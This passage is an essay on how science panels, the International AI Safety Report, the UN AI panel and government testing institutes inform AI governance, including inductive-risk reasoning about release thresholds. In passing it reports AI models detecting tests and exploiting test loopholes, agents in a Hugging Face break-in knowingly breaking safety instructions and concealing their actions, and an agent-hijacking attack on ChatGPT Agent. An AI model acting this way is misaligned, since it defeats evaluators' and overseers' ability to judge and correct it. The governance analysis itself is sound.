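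The ozone panels also gave more practical advice. Their technology panel included engineers from companies that used CFCs, who could tell governments which uses industry could give up and when. Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that this advice did much to speed up the cuts. The ozone panels also reported to governments that already had binding limits to tighten, while the IPCC reports to governments whose negotiations a few countries can delay.

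Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers, but its commercial value is closer to that of fossil fuels, and developers have no proven safe substitute to sell. There is also no AI treaty with limits that a scientific panel could help adjust. Until governments agree on one, such a panel can inform their decisions but has no direct way to bring about a binding rule.

### The International AI Safety Report

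Governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned a regular review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, published in February 2026, drew on more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel.

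Governments have less control over the International AI Safety Report than over an IPCC summary. Their nominees comment on the draft, but the writers decide what goes in. The report makes no specific policy recommendations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies also review drafts, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, provides part of the secretariat.

Two findings bear on who should govern AI. First, testing before release has become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so testers could miss a dangerous ability. Second, most risk management was still voluntary, although 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

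The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, describes an "evidence dilemma" much like Collingridge's: evidence of AI's risks emerges more slowly than its abilities grow. A review cannot remove this dilemma, but it can show officials which claims already have good support. The 2026 edition covers only risks at the frontier of AI's abilities. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which Bengio and colleagues now leave largely to a newer United Nations panel.

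### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The resolution passed by consensus, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Its terms are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025):

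- The panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.
- One co-chair comes from a developed country and one from a developing country.
- Members must disclose conflicts of interest when they are nominated and throughout their term.
- The panel reviews existing research and publishes a report each year, with shorter briefs when it thinks they are needed. The reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.
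- It may not deal with military AI.

Its first co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. UN News (2026) describes its role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

In a preliminary report in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI's abilities were growing faster than anyone's capacity to measure or govern them. The best score on one test of advanced scientific reasoning rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%, so the test is now barely useful for comparing the most capable models. The report also cites conflicting evidence on employment. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 had fallen by roughly 15%, in relative terms, in the jobs most exposed to AI, while Danish data showed almost no effect on jobs or wages. AI may have different effects under different institutions, so governments should be careful about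 copying another country's policy.

The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, but found little evidence of how well they work. It also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. For these countries, a shared review may be the only alternative to relying on what developers or foreign governments tell them.

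The panel's first brief, on 21 September, examined the break-in at Hugging Face. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), three conditions that could lead to a loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel was more worried that current training methods can lead agents to knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but said that uncertainty about one was not evidence of safety.

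Agreement between this panel and the International AI Safety Report is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent groups. Bengio leads both, at least two other people have roles in both, and the UN report cites the older report for some of its main claims.

Governments have so far used the work of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI mainly in discussion. The July report went to the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN meeting in Geneva, and Bengio attended a Security Council meeting on AI two days after the September brief. The next annual report will inform a second Dialogue in New York in May 2027, according to the web page for the panel's *Preliminary Report*. The resolution does not require any government to act on the findings or reply to them.

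| | Climate panel | Ozone panels | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments' control over the text | They approve the summary line by line | They ask the questions but do not approve the answers | Their nominees comment on drafts | They have no formal power to approve it |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | Four years at most | About a year | A year, with briefs in between |
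| What happens next | Countries negotiate and set their own targets | Members consider tightening binding limits | Governments may use it as they wish | Governments discuss it at the Global Dialogue |

### What government testing institutes do

Britain launched its AI Safety Institute at the time of the Bletchley summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, whether they can act dangerously on their own, and how easily users can get round their safeguards. It also publishes software that other testers can use. The institute is part of a government department but is not a regulator, and it does not certify models as safe.

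CAISI, the US Commerce Department's testing body, was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. It tests AI models, works on measurement standards and is AI companies' main federal contact for testing. Its evaluations include foreign models, such as those of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so CAISI could run them without permission, but only after the weights were public.

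Both institutes rely on agreements with developers to test unreleased models. Companies promised at Bletchley to let governments test their models, but Politico reported the following April that most of the leading developers had not yet given the British institute pre-release access. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that gave the American institute access to major new models before and after release. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a voluntary scheme.

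The kind of access testers get matters as much as when they get it. If they can only type questions into a finished product, its safeguards may block them, so they learn little about what someone who stole the model's weights could do. Testing a version without those safeguards shows more of the model's underlying ability. Access to the model's internal calculations might help reveal whether it is hiding something, but the UN panel says outsiders can check this in closed models only if developers give trusted evaluators deeper access than they do now. The panel adds that government experts currently mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

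Voluntary access can still produce useful results. In 2025 CAISI found two unknown flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent could have taken over the user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The company wanted to know about them because they would have hurt its customers. The arrangement would face a harder test if a finding required a six-month delay.

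The release of GPT-5.6 in 2026 came closer to such a test. OpenAI held back the general release while officials assessed the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), and the testing seems to have affected the product and its timing. CAISI could measure GPT-5.6's hacking ability, but someone else had to decide how much was acceptable, and the government did not say what result would have kept the model off the market.

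### Why a pass mark is a value judgement

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists cannot leave values entirely to others. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner's example was that people should demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

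The same reasoning applies to releasing a model. Suppose that a delay would cost society 1 unit in lost benefits and a disaster would cost 200. If p is the chance that releasing the model now causes the disaster, and waiting would remove the danger, then it is better to wait when

200 × p > 1, or p > 0.005.

Someone who puts the harm of a disaster at 200 should therefore delay the release whenever the chance of disaster exceeds 0.5%. Someone who puts the harm at 2,000 would wait at anything above 0.05%, while someone who puts it at 50 would accept a risk of up to 2%. If testers estimate the chance at 1%, the people who chose 200 and 2,000 would delay the model and the person who chose 50 would release it, even though all three accept the same evidence. The threshold also depends on how much the delay reduces the danger. If waiting only halved it, the person who chose 200 would wait only above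 1%.

Companies already make judgements about how to act on uncertain evidence of danger. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help beginners make biological weapons, and released them with extra safeguards. The developers treated the uncertain danger as real because wrongly dismissing it seemed worse than taking precautions that might prove unnecessary. Another company could have taken the same results as a reason to release its models without extra safeguards.

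One reply is that governments can set the pass mark and scientists can apply it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued similarly in 1956 that scientists need only report how probable a hypothesis is and can let others decide whether to act on it. Aviation already works roughly this way, since the engineers who calculate the risk of a catastrophic failure do not choose the acceptable limit.

This reply deals with the largest value judgement, but testing involves others. Heather Douglas showed this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), using studies of dioxin, a toxic chemical. Between 1978 and 1990, three sets of pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and counted different numbers of tumours. Some slides were borderline, and a legal limit on dioxin would not settle how to classify them. A pathologist who counts every doubtful case as cancer may cause needless regulation,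 while one who counts none may leave people exposed to a carcinogen.

AI testers face the same problem. Suppose a government rules that a model's safeguards may fail against at most 0.5% of a standard set of attacks, and testers run 300 attacks and reject any model that fails even once. A model that fails 1% of the time, twice the limit, has a 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or 5%, chance of passing. But a good model that fails only 0.1% of the time has a 1 − 0.999<sup>300</sup>, or 26%, chance of being rejected. Using fewer attacks would pass more good models, but also more bad ones. Someone must also decide whether a safeguard has failed if the model gives instructions with an error that only an expert would notice.

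A government can settle many of these questions in advance by specifying how often testers may wrongly pass or reject a model, telling them which way to lean in doubtful cases, and requiring them to publish results under both a strict and a lenient count. A second team can mark the borderline answers without seeing the first team's verdict. These measures leave some judgement to the testers, but far less than a company has when it sets its own threshold, runs the test and interprets the result.

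Setting a maximum chance of catastrophe is harder because, according to the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face case, no reliable estimate exists of how likely the worst outcomes are. Without such an estimate, a government must decide who bears the burden of proof. It can keep a model off the market until the developer makes a convincing case for its safety, or allow it until testers find evidence of danger. Scientists can describe the likely results of each rule, but choosing between the rules is a political decision.

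### How a report's wording can favour a policy

Reviewing bodies also make choices that affect policy, such as which questions to ask and which words to use. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's definition of AI leaves out the people who design and train it. Salvaggio considers this omission political because it obscures who is responsible, and points out that the panel's report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions.

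Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make a similar complaint about the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that OpenAI's agents did what their designers had set them up to do, and that the failure was in the company's security and oversight. They say the brief's focus on misaligned agents steers governments towards technical fixes and away from making companies pay for the damage.

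The criticism is partly unfair. The brief says that agents' behaviour follows from companies' choices about training and access, and it discusses liability. But emphasis can matter even when every fact is correct. A minister who reads about misaligned agents may fund research on training methods, while one who reads about careless security may propose a liability law. The panel's July report also says a balanced approach would combine binding laws with voluntary measures, which is close to a recommendation. Reviewers could reduce this problem by setting out the main rival explanations of an event and the policy each would support.

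### Slow reports and fast-moving models

A body that waits for consensus may publish too late. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* contrasts the IPCC's cycle of six to seven years with the UN panel's annual reports. Even a year is long in AI. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length grows about 3.3 to 8 times in a year.

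The panel can publish faster by issuing briefs. Its brief on Hugging Face came out about two months after OpenAI understood what had happened. But briefs get less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article, and the panel released this one as an unedited advance version. The panel also doesn't wait for unanimity. Its members broadly agree with the July report, but none has to endorse every point. Testing institutes can work even faster because they only need to report what one model did.

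A preliminary finding may be enough to justify a short delay or an urgent security warning, since officials can reverse both. A permanent rule should rest on evidence that more people have checked.

### Political and commercial pressure

The General Assembly appointed the members of the UN's artificial intelligence panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Inquirer reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Two Americans sit on the panel in a personal capacity, but the US government, which has the most power over frontier developers, has given itself a reason to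 ignore the panel's findings.

During the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, while richer countries opposed any channel for political influence. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, too much government involvement damages a panel's scientific credibility, but with too little, governments may treat its findings as irrelevant. The UN panel is freer than the IPCC to publish findings that a government dislikes, but because no government has approved its conclusions, each can disown them more easily.

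Commercial influence is a further concern. Four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) alleges that the panel also has close ties to donors who financed companies the panel has assessed. Such ties would not prove any finding wrong, but readers need to know about them. The resolution requires voluntary donations to the panel to be public, but has no such requirement for members' declarations of interest.

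Testing institutes depend more on their own governments, because ministers set their budgets and priorities. When Britain renamed its institute, it said the body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the United States renamed its own, it put more emphasis on competitiveness and the risks of foreign models. Elected governments are entitled to set such priorities, but they should not be able to change or suppress test results. A law could prevent this by giving an institute's director a fixed term and the right to publish results without details that would help an attacker.

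### Advice that governments can ignore

In 2015 governments asked the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming. At a conference in Poland in 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait blocked a statement welcoming the report. In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

Governments should be free to reject scientific advice, since it seldom covers everything they have to weigh. The danger is that they will do so without explaining why. American law reduces this danger in transport by requiring the transportation secretary to reply to each National Transportation Safety Board recommendation within 90 days and to give reasons for any refusal. Britain's Climate Change Act of 2008 similarly requires ministers to explain why if they set an emissions limit that differs from their expert committee's advice.

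A law on frontier AI could give a testing institute's warning more force. If a model missed the government's pass mark, the law could automatically block its release until the developer fixed the problem or a named official granted a written exception. Officials could still overrule the testers, but a court or legislature could then examine their reasons.
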